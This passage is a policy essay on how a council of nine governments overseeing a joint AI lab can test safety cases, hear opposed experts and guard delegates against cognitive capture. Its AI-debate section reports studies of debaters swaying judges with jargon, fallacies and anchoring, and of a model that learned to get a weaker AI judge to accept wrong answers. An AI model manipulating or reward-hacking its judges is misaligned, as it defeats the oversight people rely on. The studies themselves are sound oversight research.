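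Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range of numbers beside each probability word and to let authors narrow the range where the data allow. A safety case could do the same in every sentence that states a risk, for example "unlikely (1% to 5%)". For rarer events, "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is much more informative than "low".

But a range can hide disagreement. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) points out that "between 10% and 90%" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some say 10% and others 90%. An average can hide disagreement too. If seven specialists put a risk at 1% and two put it at 20%, the average is about 5%, which none of them believes. The staff should report the two groups separately, because the delegates will want to know what the specialists who said 20% have noticed.

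### Questions a minister can ask

A minister with half an hour can still test a safety case. The answers below are for the example lab's model.

| Question | A useful answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would change your mind? | "If it answered half the questions about any single step" | "Nothing that we can foresee" |
| Which claim is weakest? | "That we saw its best performance. Scores were still rising when we stopped" | "They are all well supported" |
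| Who disagrees? | "One of our evaluators thinks that the trial was too small. Her note is attached" | "There is a consensus" |
| What happens if you are wrong? | "We can cut off access within an hour, but we can't take back what users have learned" | "The risk is very low" |
| What is still unfinished? | "Three of the 20 hazards, all of them to do with file uploads" | "The details are in the annex" |

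The useful answers contain a number, a name or an event that somebody else can check later. The council can also turn the staff's answer about what would change their minds into a notification trigger. It can base a condition of use on the unfinished hazards, in this case no file uploads until the staff have dealt with all three.

How sure the staff need to be should depend on what would happen if they were wrong. A council might accept a case with one shaky claim for a week-long trial with 50 users whom the lab can monitor, but it should not accept the same case for publishing the model's weights, because the lab could never recall them.

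Staff will learn to expect these questions and may prepare smooth answers. The secretariat should therefore collect written answers a week before the meeting and compare them with the previous ones. If the weakest claim has stayed the same through four safety cases in a row and nobody has strengthened it, that claim deserves more of the delegates' time than the new material.

The council can also check whether the paper is readable. Before the paper goes out, the secretariat could give a two-page summary to three officials who know nothing about the model, then ask them what the lab claims, under which conditions the claim holds, and what would make it false. If two of the three get it wrong, the staff should rewrite the summary.

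### When a clear argument is false

Readers can follow every step of an argument and still reach a false conclusion. If the example lab's second team was not very good at drawing out the model's abilities, the 30% is too low, and readers won't be able to tell from the text. Clear writing may even give delegates more confidence than the evidence justifies. Haddon-Cave warned of a similar problem with the elaborate diagrams engineers use to lay out safety cases, because both makers and viewers can mistake a good picture for a good argument.

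Omissions are even harder to detect. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's staff later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report. In August it raised its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low" and said that other, similar problems had become more likely.

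A delegate could have read the February report carefully and questioned every claim in it without learning about the filters. Even asking "What is still unfinished?" would not have helped, because the authors did not know about them either. Somebody had to examine the systems, which is a job for auditors, and start from a different idea of where the danger might be.

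## Hearing opposed experts before a decision

An expert who argues against the staff has a reason to look for dangers the staff have missed. But a second expert doesn't always help, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when one does.

### One investigator or two advocates

Suppose the council can release a new model more widely than the last one, more narrowly, or on the same terms. It widens the release if it sees evidence only for doing so, narrows it if it sees evidence only of danger, and keeps the old terms if it sees both or neither. The council cannot tell how hard anybody searched for evidence, so it can reward people only according to its final decision.

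Searching for evidence on one side costs €10,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. An investigator who gets a bonus whenever the terms change therefore has a 40% chance of earning it after searching one side. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 48%, because 16% of the time the investigator finds evidence for both and the findings cancel out, leaving the terms unchanged. The second search is worthwhile to the investigator only if the bonus is at least €125,000, so the council would pay at least €60,000 on average for €20,000 of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would make the second search worthwhile.

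Using two advocates is much cheaper. Each searches for evidence on one side and gets a bonus only if the decision favours that side, which happens 24% of the time for each. A bonus of about €41,700 is enough to make the search worthwhile, and the council pays the two advocates a total of €20,000 on average, which equals the cost of their work. Dewatripont and Tirole made this argument in *Advocates* (1999), and the version here comes from *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003).

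Beniers and colleagues add a reason for advocates to search one after the other. When both search at once and one finds strong evidence early, the other can at best restore the old terms. That earns no bonus, so the other stops looking. When they search in sequence, the council can promise the second advocate a reward for restoring the old terms. Many European budgets follow this sequence, with a spending ministry first making the case for more money and the finance ministry then looking for cuts. However, searching in sequence delays the decision or, if time is short, leaves the council with less information.

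Some of these assumptions suit an AI lab, where careers depend partly on what the council decides to release. But in this model nobody can hide evidence, whereas lab staff can. Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find that advisers who disagree with the decision-maker search harder but disclose less of what they find. They still recommend choosing an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. *Partisan Advocates* finds that sincere partisans also cost less to hire than impartial investigators. The council should therefore recruit people who sincerely doubt the staff's case, and give both sides access to the same records so that neither has to rely on the other to disclose evidence.

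### Two experts who lean the same way

The direction of experts' biases matters even when they already have all the relevant information. In the single-expert model, staff who are a little too eager to deploy can convey only a rough range. Krishna and Morgan (2001) extend this model to two experts who speak in turn in *A Model of Expertise*. In their model, consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

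Suppose 0.5 is best for the council on the scale from 0 (no deployment) to 1 (published weights). An eager expert wants 0.6 and a cautious one wants 0.4. The cautious expert speaks first. The council follows that advice unless the eager expert then proposes a figure at least 0.2 higher, in which case it follows the eager expert.

Suppose the right answer is 0.5 and the eager expert wants 0.6. If the cautious expert says 0.4, the eager one can reply with 0.6 and get it. If the cautious expert says 0.5, the eager one gains nothing by objecting, because it would have to propose at least 0.7, which is no closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is. The cautious expert therefore does best by telling the truth. This works for any right answer below 0.8. Above that, the eager expert would have to propose a figure higher than 1, so the council learns only that the answer is high. With the eager expert alone, the council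 would have learned only whether the answer was above or below 0.3. Hearing both experts instead reduces its average loss by about 98%.

Two experts who each speak once can never reveal everything they know, but Krishna and Morgan find that they can in a longer debate with rebuttals. In a draft of the same paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) also show that a second expert can leave the council worse off. In their example, one expert is mildly biased and the other is more strongly biased in the same direction. If the council lets both influence its decision, its loss is about three times what it would be with the less biased expert alone.

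Two opposed extremists give the council no information. On this scale, an extremist is an expert whose preferred value is at least 0.5 away from the council's. One extremist can still be useful if a more moderate opponent speaks second, but in the draft's example the benefit disappears if the extremist speaks last.

These results are a problem for an AI lab because many frontier researchers trained in the same few groups and have moved between the same few companies. A council that asks a scientist from another lab for a second opinion may hear the same opinion again. The model exaggerates how little a like-minded expert adds, since it assumes that both experts know exactly the same things. In practice, an outsider who shares the staff's views may have run a test that the staff never tried. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies the trade-off between an adviser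 who shares the leader's views but adds little new information and a more biased one with independent or more precise knowledge.

The model also assumes that everyone knows which way each expert leans. According to *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022), one expert may be better than two when experts can hide an extreme bias. AI researchers often argue in public, so the council can look for an opponent who has criticised some releases and supported others. That record would help show which way the opponent leans, and would be some evidence that the bias is moderate.

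### When a warning is believable

The same reasoning applies to warnings from an outside body. Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, consider a government that receives a warning from an organization such as the World Health Organization. The government can set policy itself or delegate the decision to a domestic health expert, who knows more than both the government and the organization. Only the government bears the burden of acting.

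Suppose there is a 50% chance of a crisis, and the WHO reads the situation correctly 80% of the time and the expert 95%. If the WHO sees no sign of a crisis and says so, the government does nothing, which is wrong 20% of the time. If the WHO raises a false alarm instead and an open-minded expert takes over, the policy is wrong only 5% of the time. The WHO would therefore always raise the alarm, and the government, knowing this, ignores the alarm.

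Now suppose the expert may be an activist who takes every precaution whatever the evidence. A false alarm that hands the decision to an activist leads to the wrong policy 80% of the time. If the chance that the expert is an activist is above 20%, the WHO does better by being honest, so the government can believe its warnings. A difference in preferences isn't enough, because if the expert leans towards doing nothing, the WHO loses nothing by raising a false alarm, and the government again can't believe its warnings.

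At a joint lab, auditors might warn the council, which could then hand a release decision to a panel of safety specialists. The council has more reason to believe the warning if the panel is known to be stricter than the auditors. If auditors and panel come from the same circle and want the same things, the warning may look like an attempt to move the decision to friends. The model covers only one warning, but auditors who work with a council for years can also earn its trust by being right.

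### Team B and the science court

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside panels write rival estimates of Soviet military power from the agency's secret data. Critics thought the CIA's analysts were underestimating the Soviet Union. Two panels covered missile accuracy and air defence. The third, under the historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet strategy and became known as Team B. The organisers chose its members for their hard-line views.

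Team B thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had about 235. Although the team found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Defenders of the exercise reply that a challenge was reasonable because the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. But a later CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. If so, Team B raised an estimate that was already too high, and nobody had appointed a panel to argue for a lower one. The exercise also had no neutral judge, and newspapers were reporting on it within weeks.

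In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on opposing sides would argue a question of fact and cross-examine each other before judges from neighbouring fields. The judges would publish what they found to be true but not recommend a policy. A presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea in 1976, but the US government never set up such a court.

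Minnesota came closest to holding a science court in 1977, when its governor offered one to settle a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the sides could not agree on its terms. The farmers who opposed the line wanted to argue about whether anybody needed it, as well as about its effects on health. The main weakness of a science court may be that a finding of fact settles little if the parties also disagree about something else, as the delegates of nine governments often will.

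### Assigned and sincere dissent

A sincere opponent may help a council more than a staff member told to play devil's advocate. In experiments around 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups facing a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups in which someone had been told to disagree. Devil's advocates sometimes led the others to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because people feel they have dealt with an objection once someone has raised it as a formality.

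In a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups of managers and other employees making a business decision tended to look for information that supported their first choice. Sincere disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did, though a devil's advocate still helped in some respects. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocates generally improved decisions compared with advice from a single expert. A council that can't find a sincere opponent in time should probably appoint a devil's advocate.

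### Debates between AI models

The most direct evidence on lay judges comes from AI research. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers before a human who knows less than either. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth. Experimenters usually compare this kind of debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, and the assigned answer is correct half the time.

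*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people acted as judges, answering questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI models could read. The models could quote from a story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. More persuasive models made judges more accurate when the models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised them.

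*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

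| Experiment | Human judges without help | After one AI adviser | After an AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate outperformed a single adviser each time, but these figures probably overstate its advantage. The single adviser in the experiments was right only half the time, and a lab's staff are presumably right more often. The gains have also shrunk as the tasks became more like the council's. In the 2024 experiment, a judge could settle many disputes by checking a quotation. When judges had nothing to look up, they did only slightly better than chance after a debate.

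Results with AI judges are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, and found that a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Rebuttals after the first critique added almost nothing.

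Debaters can also win by unfair means. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge detective stories after a debate between two AI models. In most debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent person. The experimenters used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

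Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to persuade a weaker AI judge. The model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, even against correct answers. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, though it sometimes kept the critic from explaining a point properly.

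Carro and colleagues' results for groups of judges may be the most useful to a council of nine. When they combined the individual verdicts of several human judges by vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and to 65% when more confident judges counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In panels of identical AI judges, forcing a consensus made the verdicts worse.

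### A hearing at the example lab

The example lab could hold a hearing before each external release, so four times a year.

| Time before the vote | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | The council's secretariat appoints an opposing team of three, at least two of them from outside the lab. The team gets the same access as the staff to the stored model, the test records and the logs |
| Four weeks | The staff hand over their safety case |
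| Two weeks | The opposing team replies in at most five pages, or states that it agrees |
| One week | Both sides sign a list of what they agree on. For each remaining dispute, they write down what evidence would settle it |
| Three days | Each side speaks for 20 minutes and answers the other once. A neutral examiner and the delegates ask questions |
| One day | The examiner sends all nine governments a finding on each disputed fact |

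The staff write first so that their opponents have specific claims to criticise. At the hearing, the secretariat should draw lots to decide who speaks first, since some evidence suggests that judges favour whoever speaks second. Equal page limits and speaking times make it harder for either side to win by saying more. Every factual claim should cite a record that both sides can open, which is the closest a lab can get to verified quotations.

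The examiner should be a scientist from a neighbouring field who has worked for neither side, such as a microbiologist for a dispute about pathogens. For each disputed fact, the examiner decides whether the evidence supports the staff, supports their opponents or is inconclusive, and gives reasons. The examiner does not say whether to release the model. Each delegate then writes down a view on the disputed facts before talking to the other delegates.

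The opposing team should get a fixed fee, plus a small bonus for each point the examiner upholds. If the team earned more whenever the council refused a release, even a moderate would start to behave like an extremist.

In the case of the model that answered 60 of 200 laboratory questions correctly, the opposing team might find that it correctly answered 18 of the 20 questions about one step where beginners usually fail. Both sides would confirm that figure in writing but still disagree about whether a correct written answer helps somebody at a laboratory bench. The examiner would find the evidence insufficient to resolve this disagreement, because the trial with 60 students never included that step. The delegates would then know which experiment is missing. They could ask for it, or approve the release on condition that the model refuses questions about that step until the results are in.

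If each of the team's three members works for four weeks on a hearing, four hearings a year take 48 weeks of work, about one full-time job. This timetable is too slow for decisions on internal deployment. For those, the team, like the auditors, would have to start during the training run and work from the first version of the safety case.

### When the question is already settled

Hearing one expert from each side can make a question look more open than it is. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of various questions. People who also read one comment from each side thought the experts disagreed more than people who saw only the numbers thought they did. Politicians can use this effect deliberately. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a televised debate between opposed teams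 on climate change, even though scientists overwhelmingly agreed about its main cause. The White House stopped the plan.

The same effect could undermine a lab's staff. Even if they have shown beyond reasonable doubt that a model is harmless, a skilled opponent could make four delegates nervous enough to block its release. If the staff warn against a release, an eager advocate appointed by the council could persuade delegates to approve it. Printing the number of specialists on each side at the top of the papers would help a little, but Koehler's readers had those numbers and were still misled.

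Letting the opposing team agree with the staff would help more. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could endorse or attack an answer. Suppose one proposed release in ten is unsafe, and an opposing team that is free to agree objects to 90% of the unsafe releases and 20% of the safe ones. An objection then raises the chance that a release is unsafe from 10% to 33%, and agreement lowers it to about 1%. If the team must always object, its objection leaves the chance at 10%.

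When the team agrees, the secretariat can cancel the hearing and send the delegates a page on what the team checked, because a team that is tired or friendly with the staff could agree without checking anything. The evaluation office should compare the team's verdicts with what happened after each release, and the secretariat should replace members who always or never object.

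## Keeping delegates independent of the lab's outlook

A hearing between opposing experts helps only if the delegates are still willing to side with either one. After years of briefings and lab visits, a delegate may come to see every question the way the technical staff do. This is called cognitive capture, in which overseers adopt the worldview of the people they oversee without being bribed or pressured.

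Suppose a delegate to the example lab's council has voted to approve the last ten releases. If the delegate was bribed, a bigger bribe could change their vote. If they hope for a job at the lab, a better offer from elsewhere might change it. If the staff convinced them with good reasons, they would change sides if better evidence appeared. The law professor James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that people who have absorbed an industry's outlook respond much less to offers or arguments, because they can't easily tell where their views came from.

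These motives can mix. An official who would like to work in the industry later will feel more comfortable believing that what helps the industry also helps the public.

### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak describes three channels of influence, mostly with examples from American bank regulation before and after the 2008 crisis.

People trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the group was formed by chance. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. In 2010 an executive at a large financial institution mistook a visitor for an official of the new consumer protection agency. "No, I'm one of you," said the visitor, who came from the agency that already regulated the institution.

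People also defer to prestige, even where it is irrelevant. Bank regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between an old method everyone knew was crude and a new one famous economists supported. A diplomat reading a paper by a celebrated AI researcher is in much the same position.

People find it harder to act against those they meet regularly. The US Treasury gave its guests nothing but cookies at a 2009 meeting, but one of them, the blogger Steve Waldman, came away with more sympathy for the officials there and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little".

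Kwak expects capture to be most likely where overseers resemble the people they oversee, share their social circles and admire them. He also expects it where the industry has a social purpose and the issues are technically complex. A jointly owned AI lab could easily meet all these conditions. Because their own governments own the lab, its delegates also have a reason to identify with it that bank regulators lacked.

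### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

In *Central banks and financial crises* (2008), presented at a central banking conference that August, the economist Willem Buiter accused the US Federal Reserve of cognitive capture by Wall Street. He thought its officials had absorbed the financial sector's aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". *Buiter on the central banks* gives two of his examples: the Fed's response to the near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, and its emergency interest rate cut in January 2008, after share prices had fallen sharply. Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice-chair, defended the Fed at the same session, according to Macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008).

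The January cut shows why such a charge is hard to prove. It helped Wall Street, but economists later dated the start of a recession to December 2007, so an official with no sympathy for banks might also have cut rates. Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that a regulator's decision always has several possible explanations. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak writes that the hard part was separating capture from plain ideology.

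### How to tell capture from learning

A delegate who increasingly agrees with the staff may simply have learned something, because the staff are often right. A government can watch for three signs that something else is happening:

- The delegate no longer asks for evidence that they would have demanded in their first year.
- The delegate spends more effort defending the lab at home than questioning it on the council.
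- The delegate cannot state the strongest case against the lab's latest proposal.

The first two signs can appear in a delegate who hasn't adopted the lab's outlook. An experienced delegate already knows some of the answers, and critics at home may be wrong about the lab. The third sign is stronger evidence, because someone who has learned a subject should get better at arguing both sides of it. To test for this, each delegate could write a page once a year against a proposal they voted for, and the opposing team could check whether the page contains its main objection.

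The direction in which delegates change their minds is also evidence of whether they remain independent. Suppose a delegate has changed their mind 12 times in two years, always towards the staff's position. Even if the evidence favoured the staff 80% of the time, a delegate who followed the evidence would have only about a 7% chance of moving towards the staff all 12 times.

A government can also compare its delegate with an official who reads the same papers but has never met the staff. Suppose the delegate sides with the staff in 11 of the year's 12 votes, and the official disagrees with the delegate on five of those 11. The delegate then explains those five votes in writing. If the official finds four of the explanations convincing, the delegate has probably learned something that the papers left out. If the explanations mostly amount to "these are serious people", the government should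 worry.

This test can fail if the official is stubborn or the lab's secrecy rules prevent the delegate from explaining. It is still better than counting votes, because a captured delegate and one who oversees a well-run lab can have the same voting record.

### Delegates in Brussels

The EU offers some of the best evidence on what happens to national delegates. Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, interviewed members of the committee of EU ambassadors and their deputies that prepares ministers' decisions. They meet every week and stay for five years on average. He found that they had adopted shared norms, such as dropping a demand that fails to convince the others, even when they could have vetoed the decision. Sometimes the group exaggerates its outrage to get a government to give up an awkward position.

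The committee keeps experts from the national capitals out of the room, and one official called these experts "spies". The German ambassador Dietrich von Kyaw joked that people at home called him the permanent traitor instead of the permanent representative, since the two titles differ by only a few letters in German. Lewis concludes that the ambassadors kept their national loyalties but added a commitment to reaching agreement.

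Beyers, in *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, found less effect from time spent in Brussels. He studied national officials in 89 of the EU Council's working groups. Those with more exposure to Brussels were not consistently more likely to see their role as serving Europe as a whole. Elite attitudes in their home countries mattered more. Belgian officials who thought their government coordinated its policy badly were more inclined to take the European view. Almost all the Belgians he interviewed in depth said that the appropriate course was to follow the European Commission.

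Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed senior European Commission officials, who are staff rather than delegates. She analysed 198 responses from 1996 and 2002, measuring support for European over national authority on a seven-point scale. Each year of service raised support by 0.014 points, an effect that was not statistically significant. At that rate, a neutral official would need about 71 years to move up one point. Officials who had joined before the age of 30 would need about 13 years. Across the whole group, a federal home country or a career in a national ministry explained more of the differences in support than years in the Commission did.

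These studies suggest that time in an institution does not by itself make people adopt its outlook. But they dealt with opinions on European integration, which most officials had formed long before they reached Brussels. Few delegates will arrive at an AI lab with firm opinions on how to test a model, so the staff's approach may be the first one they learn. Beyers' Belgian result is probably the most useful for a lab, because it suggests that a delegate with weak support at home will look to the institution for guidance.

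### The two loyalties of IMF directors

The IMF's Executive Directors have divided loyalties because they are officers of the Fund, which pays them, and also represent the countries that chose them. In a statement on data integrity, the IMF's board asked for rules on how staff deal with directors' offices, taking account of this "dual role". A director can also influence the Fund, for example by pressing staff to soften a report about the director's own country.

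Directors also depend on the management they are supposed to oversee. In the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2008 governance report, more than three-quarters of board members thought the board did too little to assess management's performance. Management chaired two of the board's nine standing committees and selected the chairs of the other seven. The chair prepared the official summaries of board discussions, which did not consistently cover minority views.

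None of this proves that directors thought like the staff, whom the evaluators accused of groupthink in 2011. But directors who rely on management for their agenda and committee chairs have fewer chances to form their own views. A joint lab's council should choose its own chairs, and each government should pay its own delegate.

### Small circles, shares and borrowed tools

AI governance draws on a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for both labs and governments. Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser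 to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity.

These moves are not evidence that anyone was captured, and the institutes could hardly have tested frontier models without people who had built them. But Kwak points out that when such moves are normal, they affect even officials who never want an industry job, because their former colleagues now work in the industry they oversee.

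Shares create an ordinary financial conflict of interest, which is easier to deal with. Delegates and their advisers should sell shares in AI companies before they take office, though they can keep broad index funds. Anyone who joins from a private lab with shares they cannot sell should disclose them and stay out of decisions that could affect that company, including contracts and releases of competing models.

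Delegates may also come to depend on the lab for information. If a delegate spends ten hours a month with the lab's staff and one with its critics, the staff's way of framing a question will soon seem natural. The same can happen if a delegate asks the lab's own model to summarise a safety case. Delegates, like the evaluators, should therefore use another developer's model, and the secretariat should publish each year how many hours delegates spent with staff and with critics.

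### How long delegates should serve

Fixed terms limit how long delegates have to grow close to the staff, but each departing delegate takes knowledge with them. The table is based on the assumptions that a new delegate needs a year to become useful and that the nine governments replace their delegates at different times.

| Length of term | Share of the term spent learning | Delegates in their first year, on average (of nine) |
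|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 33% | 3 |
| 5 years | 20% | 1.8 |
| 8 years | 12.5% | 1.1 |

With two-year terms, the council would usually have only four or five experienced delegates, fewer than the six votes it needs to approve anything. The newer delegates would have to rely on the staff's explanations, so very short terms could increase the dependence they are meant to prevent.

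Hooghe's results offer some support for moving officials between posts. Contrary to her expectation, service in the Commission's most powerful departments did not make officials more supportive of European authority. She attributes this to mobility, since senior officials spent less than five years in a post on average. Staff may also leave a post earlier than planned. The IMF wanted its country team leaders to stay for three years, but their average tenure has generally been shorter.

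A single five-year term therefore seems a reasonable compromise for the example lab. An eight-year term would save little more learning time. Much of what a delegate learned about AI in the first year will also be out of date by the sixth, while the friendships remain. A three-month overlap with their predecessor would help new delegates learn the job faster. Governments should still be able to recall a delegate early, because delegates, unlike the head of the evaluation office, represent their governments.

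### Support from home, dissent and waiting periods

Each government could send two people, a political delegate who votes and a technical delegate who advises. The technical delegate can follow the staff's arguments but is more likely to admire the staff and want to work with them. The political delegate has less in common with the staff but may simply adopt the technical delegate's opinion. The two should therefore report to different ministries and write separate notes before each vote. If their five-year terms start two and a half years apart, at least one of them will always have more than a year's experience in the role.

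A reviewer who stays in the capital is probably the best protection for the time it takes. At three days per vote, the council's 12 votes a year would take 36 working days. The reviewer should receive the papers directly from the secretariat, because delegates can manage what their governments hear, as Lewis's ambassadors did. Reviewers will miss things that people learn only by visiting a lab, which may make them too cautious, so they should advise the government but have no veto over the delegate. Smaller countries could share a reviewer.

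The council should also record each delegate's vote and reasons, including objections the delegate later dropped, so that each government can see when its delegate stopped objecting. The IMF's board still normally decides by consensus, according to a 2018 update by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. The board agreed to keep transcripts of its informal meetings and make them available to directors after complaints about how it had approved the Greek programme. The council's record could stay confidential for the first five years, like the staff's record of dropped options.

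Delegates who vote yes should also state the best argument for voting no. In experiments that Kwak cites, plaintiffs and defendants who had to list the weaknesses of their own case lost their bias towards it and settled more easily.

Delegates and their advisers would have less reason to please a future employer if they could not work for the lab, its contractors or its competitors for a year after leaving. But a good engineer may refuse a post that ends with a year out of the field, so governments could pay former delegates during this waiting period. At €120,000 each, with an average of 1.8 of the nine voting delegates leaving each year, this would cost about €216,000 a year, and about twice as much if it also covered their technical colleagues. A waiting period would do little about capture through friendship or admiration, so it cannot replace the reviewer at home.

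Governments should not reward opposition for its own sake. A delegate who knows agreement looks suspicious may vote against good proposals to appear independent, and staff who expect this will stop explaining their doubts. Kwak warns that close contact, which makes capture possible, also helps people share information. Delegates should therefore keep visiting the lab and talking to its engineers, and their governments should judge them by the reasons they give, whichever way they vote.
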